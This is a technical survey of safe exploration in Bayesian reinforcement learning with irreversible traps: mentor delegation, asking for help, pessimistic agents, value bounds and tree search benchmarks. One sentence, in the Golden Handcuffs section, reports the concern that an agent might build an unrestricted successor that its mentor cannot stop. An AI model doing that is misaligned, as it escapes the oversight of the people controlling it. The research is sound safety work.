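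Planning with average transition probabilities can be misleading too. Suppose a door is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get out eventually. In reality, the agent has a 1/2 chance of never getting out.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that imposing their condition exactly is NP-hard. In the proof, the way home leads through the clauses of a formula. The agent picks one literal from each clause and gets stuck if that literal is false. The truth values are hidden and random, so the agent has a nonzero chance of getting home if and only if the formula is satisfiable. With $n$ variables, that chance may be only $2^{-n}$, so the proof concerns very low safety levels. Its prior also covers $2^n$ hypotheses without listing them.

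The clause problem gives a stronger result. Suppose the agent leaves home through a one-way door and can return only by making the hidden clause true. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish a trip with a guaranteed return from one where the best chance of return is barely above 7/8, even with an explicit prior. If transitions are random and the agent must be certain to return under every hypothesis, finding a return policy is the PSPACE-complete reachability problem studied by van der Vegt and colleagues.

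Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average transition probabilities $\bar P$ but add a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

The expectation is over hypotheses. With this penalty, the computed chance of return is never higher than the true one. If the door is unlocked with probability 0.9, the penalty is −0.18 per attempt, and the value $v$ of trying until it opens satisfies

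$$v=-0.18+0.9+0.1v .$$

This gives $v=0.8$, while the true chance of getting out is 0.9. The planner first finds the return policy with the best bound, then uses a linear program to find the best exploring policy that keeps the bound at or above $\delta$. Both steps take polynomial time.

In one experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could go down steep slopes but not climb them. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the entropy of its terrain map by 7,680 at $\delta=0.98$ and by 35,975 at $\delta=0.70$. Without a safety condition, it got stuck in a crater and the reduction was only 3,214. Planning a step took about 5 to 11 seconds with the condition and 1.6 seconds without it.

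The guarantee covers the chance of return but doesn't limit how far the agent's reward falls below that of the best safe policy or the Bayes-optimal one. A strict return rule can forbid the right choice. In the two-button problem with a quick test, an agent that has identified the good button is not allowed to press it, because it could not return from Heaven. It stays at the panel and earns nothing, while the Bayes-optimal value is close to 1.

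### Expanding the set of safe actions

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm for deterministic MDPs that starts from a known safe set and cautiously expands it. Its guarantee that the agent can return from the states it visits is similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's, but the algorithm needs less computation. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an "expanding safety envelope" also starts from known safe actions, but it allows irreversible steps once the agent knows they are good.

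Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for every state. None of these actions may be a trap under that hypothesis, and at least one in each state must be optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. With an explicit prior, a planner can compute these lists by solving each MDP separately.

For example, suppose an agent starts at a panel with buttons A and B. The good button leads to a garden and the other to Hell. The garden has two levers, C and D, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell. Each place also has a test that lights a red or blue lamp, with probabilities that depend on which choice is good there, and then returns the agent to where it was. There are four hypotheses:

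| Hypothesis | Safe list at the panel | Safe list in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Test, A | Test, C |
| X2 | Test, A | Test, D |
| Y1 | Test, B | Test, C |
| Y2 | Test, B | Test, D |

The agent chooses at random among the actions that are on the safe lists of all remaining hypotheses. If X1 is true, it proceeds as follows:

1. At the panel, only the test is on all four lists. The agent repeats it until the lamp's colours show that A is the good button, which rules out Y1 and Y2.
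2. Button A is on both remaining lists, so the agent may now press it. It soon does so and reaches the garden.
3. In the garden, only the test is on both lists. The agent repeats it until it can rule out X2.
4. Lever C is now known to be safe, and the agent pulls it.

The procedure fails if the agent reaches a state where no action is on every remaining list. Without the first test, this happens immediately. If the agent can also wait at the panel, it waits forever and learns nothing, which also counts as a failure.

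A planner can check in advance whether the procedure will succeed, in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Under any one hypothesis, an agent moving at random eventually enters a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. These sets do not overlap, so there are at most $|S|$ of them. For each set, the planner works out which hypotheses the agent could rule out there and which actions this would add. In later rounds, the agent might reach overlapping sets with different knowledge. Kosoy argues that the planner can merge such cases, because this removes only outcomes better than those that remain. Each useful round rules out at least one hypothesis, so there are fewer than $m$ such rounds.

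By contrast, deciding whether any policy can bring Bayesian regret to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 is NP-hard. The check avoids this difficulty because it can reject priors for which such a policy exists. In the clause problem, one clause may need $x_5$, its last variable, to be true while another needs it to be false. Then neither value is on every safe list, so the procedure can fail even if a satisfying assignment would win under every hypothesis.

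The procedure is meant to match the informed agent in the long run, but Kosoy leaves open what regret bound it can achieve. The check shows where the agent ends up but not how long it takes to get there, which can be exponentially long if the agent moves at random. Noisy tests also never completely rule out a hypothesis in finite time.

Another open question is what to do when the procedure fails for the full prior. One could look for the most probable set of hypotheses for which it succeeds. Kosoy speculates that finding this set may be intractable but that a fast algorithm could find one that is nearly as probable. How close the algorithm could get may depend on the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about the limits of approximation algorithms.

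Kosoy suggests treating very damaging but reversible mistakes the same way as irreversible ones. Most regret bounds depend on the worst mistake the agent could make, even if that mistake is easy to avoid.

### What should an approximate planner achieve?

For priors that offer no safe way to learn everything, Kosoy sets two requirements for an approximation algorithm. First, it should guarantee a value, relative to the Bayes-optimal value, that is close to the best any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. Second, over a long lifetime, it should come close to the Bayes-optimal value when there are no traps, and when the traps are small, it should lose only in proportion to their size.

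Requiring the loss to be proportionate to the severity of the traps rules out a planner that checks every hypothesis for traps and then picks one of two methods. This planner uses posterior sampling if it finds no traps, and otherwise uses the simple rule that guarantees $1/m$ of the Bayes-optimal value. If one hypothesis contained a trap that loses a millionth of the value, the planner's guarantee would drop from nearly all of the Bayes-optimal value to $1/m$ of it.

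Kosoy also proposes measuring improvement from a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{V^\pi-V^{\pi_0}}{V^*-V^{\pi_0}} .$$

A policy scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline and 1 if it is Bayes-optimal. Adding a constant to every policy's value does not change the score, so the score also makes sense when rewards can be negative. In the tiger problem, a baseline that opens a door immediately has a value of −45. The rule that stops at a lead of two earns about 4, compared with 5.2 for the best rule, so it scores 0.98 against this baseline.

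The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline in the chained clause problem is declining to play, no fast planner can reliably do noticeably better than that unless P equals NP, so none can guarantee a fixed score above zero. Any useful general guarantee of this kind must therefore restrict the baseline or the prior, or let the guaranteed score shrink as the problem grows.

In a more speculative sketch, Kosoy describes an agent that learns about its own planning computations. Kosoy assumes the agent can quickly compute the probability of each possible next observation after any history, so it can simulate its prior as often as it likes. One algorithm looks for a simple model that approximates the results, such as a small finite-state machine that specifies safe actions. This algorithm can learn by trial and error because simulated traps do no harm. A second algorithm uses the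 simple model to plan the agent's real actions. The agent repeats the search with its current belief as evidence arrives, because new evidence may make a complicated problem simple.

In the clause problem where setting every variable to true always wins, an agent could discover this pattern by simulating the problem, while posterior sampling may win with probability only $1/m$. If a formula has no simple pattern, the simulations may not help. The agent's value is meant to be close to what the best simple model predicts, but no theorem yet supports the proposal. The proposal also assumes that running the simulations causes no lasting damage in the real world.

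### Handing over a decision

A mentor can supply information that the prior lacks. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may let a mentor choose the action on any step, and it observes that choice. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Within these limits, the mentor may act at random.

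The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling in which each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether there is any remaining hypothesis under which the mentor would never take it. If there is, the action may be a trap, so the agent lets the mentor decide. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. In the two-button problem without a test, the agent lets the mentor decide once, and the mentor presses the good button. This reduces the regret from at least 1/2 to about 0.

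With $m$ hypotheses, the normalised regret is at most a constant times

$$\Big(m^6\ln m\,\big(\tfrac1\epsilon+|A|\big)(\mathfrak t+1)(1-\gamma)\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $\mathfrak t$ measures the cost of recoverable mistakes, averaged over the hypotheses. Halving this bound takes a lifetime 16 times as long and about twice as many calls to the mentor. The bound is very loose for short lifetimes. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\mathfrak t=9$, it falls below 1 only after about 280 million steps, if the constant is 1.

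The regret is measured against the informed agent, not the mentor, so an agent with a mentor can do better than the Bayes-optimal policy of an agent without one. In the clause problem with all eight clauses on three variables, no unaided agent can win with probability above 7/8, but an agent with a suitable mentor can win with probability close to 1 over a long lifetime. The algorithm takes polynomial time per step with an explicit prior. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the mentor makes the choices that the planner cannot work out.

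### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent may face so many situations that it never sees the same one twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this case without a prior over environments. On each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The average risk per step has to be extremely low, because at 1% per step the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000.

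The agent never observes the risk, but it can ask what the mentor would do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $d$ apart, taking the mentor's action for $x'$ in situation $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. Even under this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

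The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a learner who is told the right answer after each prediction can limit its mistakes to a fixed number. Then, as the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, and so does the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor.

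Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to total reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Their agent works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action in the current state.
2. It finds the nearest state in which it has already asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If that state is too far away, it asks for help and copies the mentor.
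4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, and occasionally asks anyway to improve its predictions.

An agent that enters a trap can lose the reward of all $T$ steps. If the total chance of a harmful departure from the mentor's behaviour is $R$, the agent can lose about $TR$ in expectation, or about $R$ per step. The algorithm makes $R$ go to zero as $T$ grows, so the average loss per step does too.

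Learning is much slower when states have many features. If $n$ numbers describe a state, bringing the average loss down to 0.1 takes on the order of $10^{2n+2}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 10,000 steps for $n=1$ but $10^{22}$ for $n=10$. The agent also needs an accurate measure of distance between states. The algorithm must also approximate the mentor's policy class by a finite list, which takes a lot of computation.

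### What happens to an agent that tries everything?

An agent without a mentor could aim for asymptotic optimality, which ignores the harm from traps it has already entered. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that achieves this in every computable environment, provided the agent's effective lifetime is bounded.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent almost certainly ends up destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that its value in the true environment does not approach the maximum possible. An incapacitated agent is one that no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

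The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it performed some sequence of actions, such as walking off a cliff, only ten times, although it kept getting the chance to do so. A second environment could be identical until the eleventh attempt and give maximum reward forever after it. The agent would behave the same way in both and never make that attempt, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in the second. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying, and if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, one eventually will.

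A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma=0.9$ and two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that time never comes. At the start, the second action is worth trying because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward of 1 is 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again.

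Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with traps, the mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own. The guarantee does not cover mistakes that Mentee makes when it acts on its own beliefs.

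In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address irreversible mistakes by making the agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from a new situation and much to lose. It calls a mentor whenever its best expected value is −1 or below. If it assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, that value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L=999$, the agent calls the mentor whenever $p$ is at least 0.002.

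The prior covers all computable environments, so the agent can never rule out that some unprecedented event will bring $-L$ forever. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause an event if $L$ is at least a constant times $2^K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. For a 100-bit program, this threshold is about $10^{30}$ times the constant. But the upper bound on the number of safety calls grows in proportion to $L$, so protection against complicated events may require an enormous number of calls.

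The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors. At $\gamma=0.99$, these periods may take up about half of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

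### What if the mentor performs poorly?

The table compares the four guarantees. $T$ is the number of steps, or the effective lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ for delegative reinforcement learning. The rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Value compared with | Average shortfall | Calls to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Informed agent | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{1/4}$ |
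| Asking in unfamiliar states | Mentor | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Mentee | Mentor | Goes to zero, no rate given | Vanishing share of steps |
| Golden Handcuffs | Best mentor, from the agent's current position | Small on all but about $T^{2/3}$ steps | $T^{2/3}$ |

An agent can match a poor mentor and still fall far below the Bayes-optimal value. In the two-button problem with $\gamma=0.99$ and a 10-step test, the Bayes-optimal policy earns about 0.90. A mentor who never touches anything earns 0, so an agent that also does nothing has no regret relative to the mentor.

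Delegative reinforcement learning rules out this mentor by requiring that the mentor have some probability of taking an optimal action in every state. That is a strong assumption when the right action is hard to find, because the mentor must also never choose a trap. The agent that asks in unfamiliar states ignores rewards and only imitates, so it cannot deliberately improve on its mentor. Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent plan for themselves and may do better than their mentors, but they aren't guaranteed to. Pessimism can even prevent improvement. If no mentor has ever pressed a button and $L$ is large enough, the Golden Handcuffs agent will never press it, even after the test has shown that it is safe.

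An agent with an explicit prior can partly remedy this if it can predict how the mentor would act under each hypothesis. Before it starts, it can simulate both the mentor and the $1/m$ rule and follow whichever gets more reward on average. Its average reward is then at least the mentor's and at least $1/m$ of the Bayes-optimal value, apart from sampling error.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the problem. In the two-button problem, a planner can use one short calculation to do far better than an idle mentor. In the chained clause problem, no fast planner without help can guarantee doing noticeably better than a mentor who always declines to play.

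## How can one measure a practical planner's distance from the Bayes optimum?

Hardness results describe the worst problems, and a planner may do much better on the problem it faces. To estimate the planner's value, we can draw a hypothesis from the prior, run the planner in that environment, record the normalised reward, and average over many runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most 0.005. No policy has a higher value than the Bayes-optimal one, so the planner's true value $L$ is a lower bound on $V^*$.

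Given a lower bound $L$ on the planner's value and an upper bound $U$ on the optimal value $V^*$, the planner's approximation ratio is at least $L/U$ and its additive error is at most $U-L$. If $L=0.60$ and $U=0.62$, the planner earns at least 96% of the optimal value, even if $V^*$ itself is unknown. If $U=0.95$ instead, either the policy or the bound may be poor. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give accurate upper bounds on every chained clause problem, because those bounds would distinguish satisfiable formulas from those on the low side of Håstad's gap, which is NP-hard.

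### Telling the agent the answer

Extra information cannot lower the best achievable value, since an agent can ignore it. The simplest upper bound therefore comes from telling the agent the true hypothesis at the start. We compute this bound, the informed agent's value $V^{\text{inf}}$, by solving $m$ ordinary MDPs and averaging their values. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, point out that such bounds are limited because perfect information is quite valuable in many problems.

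When there are traps, knowing the true hypothesis can be extremely valuable. In the graph problem with $m$ vertices that are all neighbours of one another, the best policy survives with probability $1/m$, while the informed agent always survives. The informed agent's value, $V^{\text{inf}}$, is therefore too high a bound by a factor of $m$. When rewards are non-negative, the bound cannot be too high by more than this factor, because following the best policy for some hypothesis always earns at least $V^{\text{inf}}/m$.

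A tighter bound, known as QMDP, delays the news by one step. The agent chooses its present action under its actual belief and learns the true hypothesis immediately afterwards:

$$U_Q=\max_a\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best value under hypothesis $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ first. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the QMDP bound is never looser than the fully informed bound. Both bounds require solving the same $m$ MDPs.

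If the agent in the two-button problem has to press a button immediately, the QMDP bound is 0.5, which is exactly right. Adding a single harmless action, waiting, loosens the bound to $\gamma$, or 0.99 at $\gamma=0.99$, because QMDP assumes that the agent will know the good button one step later.

QMDP also defines a policy, which takes the action that attains the maximum. In this example the agent waits because QMDP assumes it is about to learn the truth. Waiting teaches it nothing, so it keeps waiting, never presses anything and earns 0. Adding the 10-step test does not help, because QMDP still scores waiting higher than testing (0.99 against 0.90). Hauskrecht mentions that QMDP policies sometimes never gather information, though this is not true of every problem.

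Hauskrecht's own proposal, the fast informed bound, is tighter still for general POMDPs. In effect, it lets the agent see each hidden state one step late, together with the current observation. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP it is no tighter than QMDP, because the previous hidden state already includes the true hypothesis. Longer delays do tighten the bound. If the agent learns the hypothesis only after $d$ steps, the bound for two buttons without a test is the larger of 0.5 and $\gamma^d$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ it becomes exact at $d=69$. But the planner then has to solve the first $d$ steps exactly, which in general takes time exponential in $d$.

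### Charging for the answer

Another approach is to tell the agent everything and subtract from its reward what it gains from knowing. Brown and Smith introduced this method with Peng Sun in 2010, generalising earlier bounds on option prices, and review it in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2022). *Information Relaxation Bounds for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Brown and Haugh, 2014) applies it to discounted problems without a deadline.

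The charge (Brown and Smith call it a penalty) depends on an estimate $\hat V$ of the Bayes-optimal value. Suppose an ordinary agent in state $s$ would hold belief $w$. If it took action $a$ and arrived in $x$, its belief would become $w_x$, and the estimated worth of that outcome is

$$G(a,x)=(1-\gamma)\,r(x)+\gamma\hat V(x,w_x).$$

When the informed agent takes action $a$ and arrives in $s'$, it pays

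$$c(a,s')=G(a,s')-\sum_{x}\Big(\sum_i w_iP_i(x\mid s,a)\Big)G(a,x).$$

Each penalty is the value of the actual outcome minus the value an ordinary agent would have expected, both estimated with $\hat V$. A negative penalty adds to the agent's reward, and penalties are discounted like rewards. An ordinary agent's penalties average zero, so they leave its expected value unchanged. The informed agent could copy any ordinary policy, so its best expected value after penalties is at least $V^*$. This upper bound on $V^*$ is valid however bad the estimate $\hat V$ is.

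If $\hat V$ equals $V^*$, the bound is exact. Subtracting the charge from the actual worth $G(a,s')$ leaves the expected worth, which is at most $V^*(s,w)$ for every action. By backward induction, the informed agent's total after charges never exceeds $V^*$. In practice we do not know $V^*$, so we use an approximation such as QMDP.

In the two-button problem, Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, so pressing A is worth 0.5 on average. If an agent knows A is good and presses it, it receives 1 minus a penalty of 0.5, leaving 0.5. If it presses B instead, it receives 0 and has 0.5 added, so it also ends with 0.5. Waiting has no penalty but delays the outcome. The bound is therefore 0.5, even though we calculated the penalties from the QMDP estimate, which overrates waiting. The estimate only has to be accurate about how much the possible outcomes of a press differ in value.

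The same calculation works for the five-vertex graph from earlier, in which vertex 1 is joined to 2, 3 and 4, and vertex 4 to 5. Ignoring discounting, the QMDP bound is 0.8, because skipping vertex 1 loses only if vertex 1 is the hidden one. With charges based on QMDP, the informed agent nets 0.80 if the hidden vertex is 1 and 0.55 otherwise, which gives an average, and so an upper bound, of 0.60. The QMDP policy also has value 0.60, so it is optimal.

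| Problem | Bayes-optimal value | Fully informed bound | QMDP bound | Bound with charges from QMDP | Value of the QMDP policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, waiting allowed | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same with a 10-step test | 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Five-vertex graph | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 vertices, all neighbours | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the estimate is badly wrong. QMDP treats an agent that has survived the first vertex as almost certain to win, so the estimated value of skipping that vertex is 0.98. If the hidden vertex is the first one, the informed agent skips it and loses in order to collect a refund of 0.98. As the number of vertices grows, the bound tends to $1/e\approx0.37$, while the true value goes to zero. The correct estimate, one divided by the number of remaining hypotheses, would make the bound exact.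 Good estimates are harder to find for arbitrary graphs, because Zuckerman's theorem also limits how accurate a fast upper bound can be.

The charges can also make the informed agent's problem hard. Without them, it faces an ordinary MDP for each hypothesis, but the charges force it to track the belief that an agent without its extra information would hold, which depends on the whole history. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2017), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by simulating the observations in advance from a fixed policy and reweighting the rewards to correct for the agent's actual choices. This fixes the belief at each step, so the remaining problem can be solved by dynamic programming.

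### How tight are the bounds in practice?

Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli tested their method on a robot in a maze. The robot starts on a random square and has ten moves to reach a goal. Its sensors miss a wall 10% of the time and report a non-existent one 5% of the time, and its moves succeed 89% of the time. The best policy they found reaches the goal with probability 91.96%. The bounds on the best possible probability are:

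- 94.08% if the robot always knows its position
- 93.82% with QMDP
- 93.04% with the fast informed bound
- 92.64% if it learns its position two steps late
- 92.06% if it foresees all its sensor readings but pays charges based on the two-step estimate.

The policy is therefore within about 0.1 percentage points of the optimum. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli also prove that penalties based on any of the first four estimates give a bound at least as tight as the estimate. Even the crudest bound is close here because the robot has good sensors and soon learns most of what it needs to know.

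Information is worth more in Brown and Smith's example of a shop that must learn which products sell. Each product has a fixed but unknown demand rate, and the shop observes sales only of the products it displays. With 50 products, 10 on display at a time and 12 periods, a good heuristic sells 2,373 units on average. A shop that knew the demand rates could sell about 3,074. This is an upper bound on the optimum, so the heuristic reaches at least 77% of the optimum. Subtracting a penalty for this knowledge lowers the bound to 2,386, which raises the guarantee to 99.4%.

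With five products, the heuristic sells 224.27 units and the charged bound is 225.71, an estimated gap of 0.6%. The bound comes from only 100 simulated cases, and its standard error of 2.41 is larger than the gap. A different relaxation, in which the shop knows future demand instead of the rates, gives a bound of 227.95 with a standard error of 0.59, so one or two percent is a safer estimate of the gap.

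Neither example contains a trap. The shop can change its display in the next period, and the robot can retrace its steps, although it may run out of moves.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

The bounds can judge any policy, but a planner still has to find a good one. Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), which Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, aims directly at the Bayes-optimal action. Before each real action, it runs many simulations, each of which goes as follows:

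1. Draw one hypothesis from the agent's current belief.
2. Move down a tree of possible histories. At each node, take the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus of $c\sqrt{\ln N/N_a}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node and $N_a$ the number of times the search has tried action $a$ there. The drawn hypothesis determines the next state.
3. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it, and finish the run with a simple default policy.
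4. Update the average rewards along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree. It then updates its belief using what actually happens and starts a new search.

Posterior sampling also draws a hypothesis, but it acts as if that hypothesis were true. BAMCP chooses an action at each node using only the simulated history, so it makes the same choice under every hypothesis that fits that history. In the two-button problem with a test, pressing A succeeds in half the simulations and averages 0.5, while testing first approaches 0.90 once the search has learned to use the result. The search doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the simulations that reach a node already contain the hypotheses in the right proportions. It also draws only the transition probabilities a simulation needs, which saves a lot of time when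 there are many states.

Guez, Silver and Dayan prove that the estimated value at the root of the search tree converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a chosen precision, as the number of simulations goes to infinity. This holds with or without traps, because a simulated catastrophe does no real damage. But the theorem does not bound the number of simulations needed. A polynomial bound would contradict the hardness of the clause problem, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

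The search can be slow even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the agent can stay outside a corridor and earn 0.5 per step, or enter it and try to reach heaven at the far end by making 20 moves in a row, each with two options, one of them fatal. Dynamic programming solves this almost instantly, but a simulation that moves at random survives about once in a million attempts. Until one succeeds, the averages don't show that entering is worthwhile.

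Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, give a related algorithm, BFS3, that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound and, among the sampled outcomes, the one whose value is most uncertain. They show that BFS3 is nearly Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps if two conditions hold: the search would find good plans within its budget if given the true MDP, and a limited number of observations is enough to estimate each transition. In the worst case, which resembles the corridor, the search needs a number of simulated runs exponential in its depth. They call their assumption that far fewer are enough "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". Like Kolter and Ng's, their guarantee limits the number of bad steps, so it does not limit the loss from a single step into a trap.

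### What the benchmark scores measure

Guez, Silver and Dayan compared BAMCP with earlier methods on four standard tasks, including two grid worlds and a maze. They allowed 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step and tuned each method's settings. The table gives average total rewards. SBOSS draws several hypotheses and combines them optimistically. The exploration bonus is Kolter and Ng's.

| Method | Double-loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's Maze |
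|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| Exploration bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

BAMCP scores highest on every task, by a wide margin on the two on the right, but this ranking doesn't show how far it is from the optimum. On Double-loop, BAMCP and the exploration bonus differ by less than half a percent, which could mean that both are nearly optimal or that both miss the same better policy. An upper bound on the optimal value would help distinguish these cases. The only comparison with a known optimum uses bandit problems, for which Gittins indices give the Bayes-optimal policy, and BAMCP converged to it. The same check is possible for problems with traps and only a few deterministic hypotheses, where dynamic programming can find the exact optimal value.

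*Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a later experiment in which mistakes are penalized but not permanent. An agent inspects mushrooms from a real dataset one at a time and eats or ignores each. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring a mushroom earns 0. About 52% are edible, so a mushroom eaten at random loses 4.6 on average, and eating has a positive expected reward only if the chance of poison is below 25%. Starting with no data, BAMCP earned a positive total reward. Posterior sampling did worse with the same statistical model, and Guez and colleagues suspect that it was too optimistic.

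These scores do not measure distance from the Bayes optimum either, because the mushrooms did not come from the agent's prior. $V^*$ is an average over environments drawn from the prior, and an agent may earn more or less than $V^*$ in any particular environment. To compare a planner with $V^*$, one has to draw the test environments from the planner's prior.

Upper bounds can also guide the search. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) adapts the charged bounds to the subproblems inside a search tree. The method samples an entire future, finds the best actions given full knowledge of that future, and subtracts the charges. The planner can then discard any action whose upper bound is below what another action is sure to earn. In the three-state trap with two buttons, for example, even the uncharged bound on pressing either button is 0.5. Staying at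 Start earns 0.9, so the planner can rule out both buttons without searching further.
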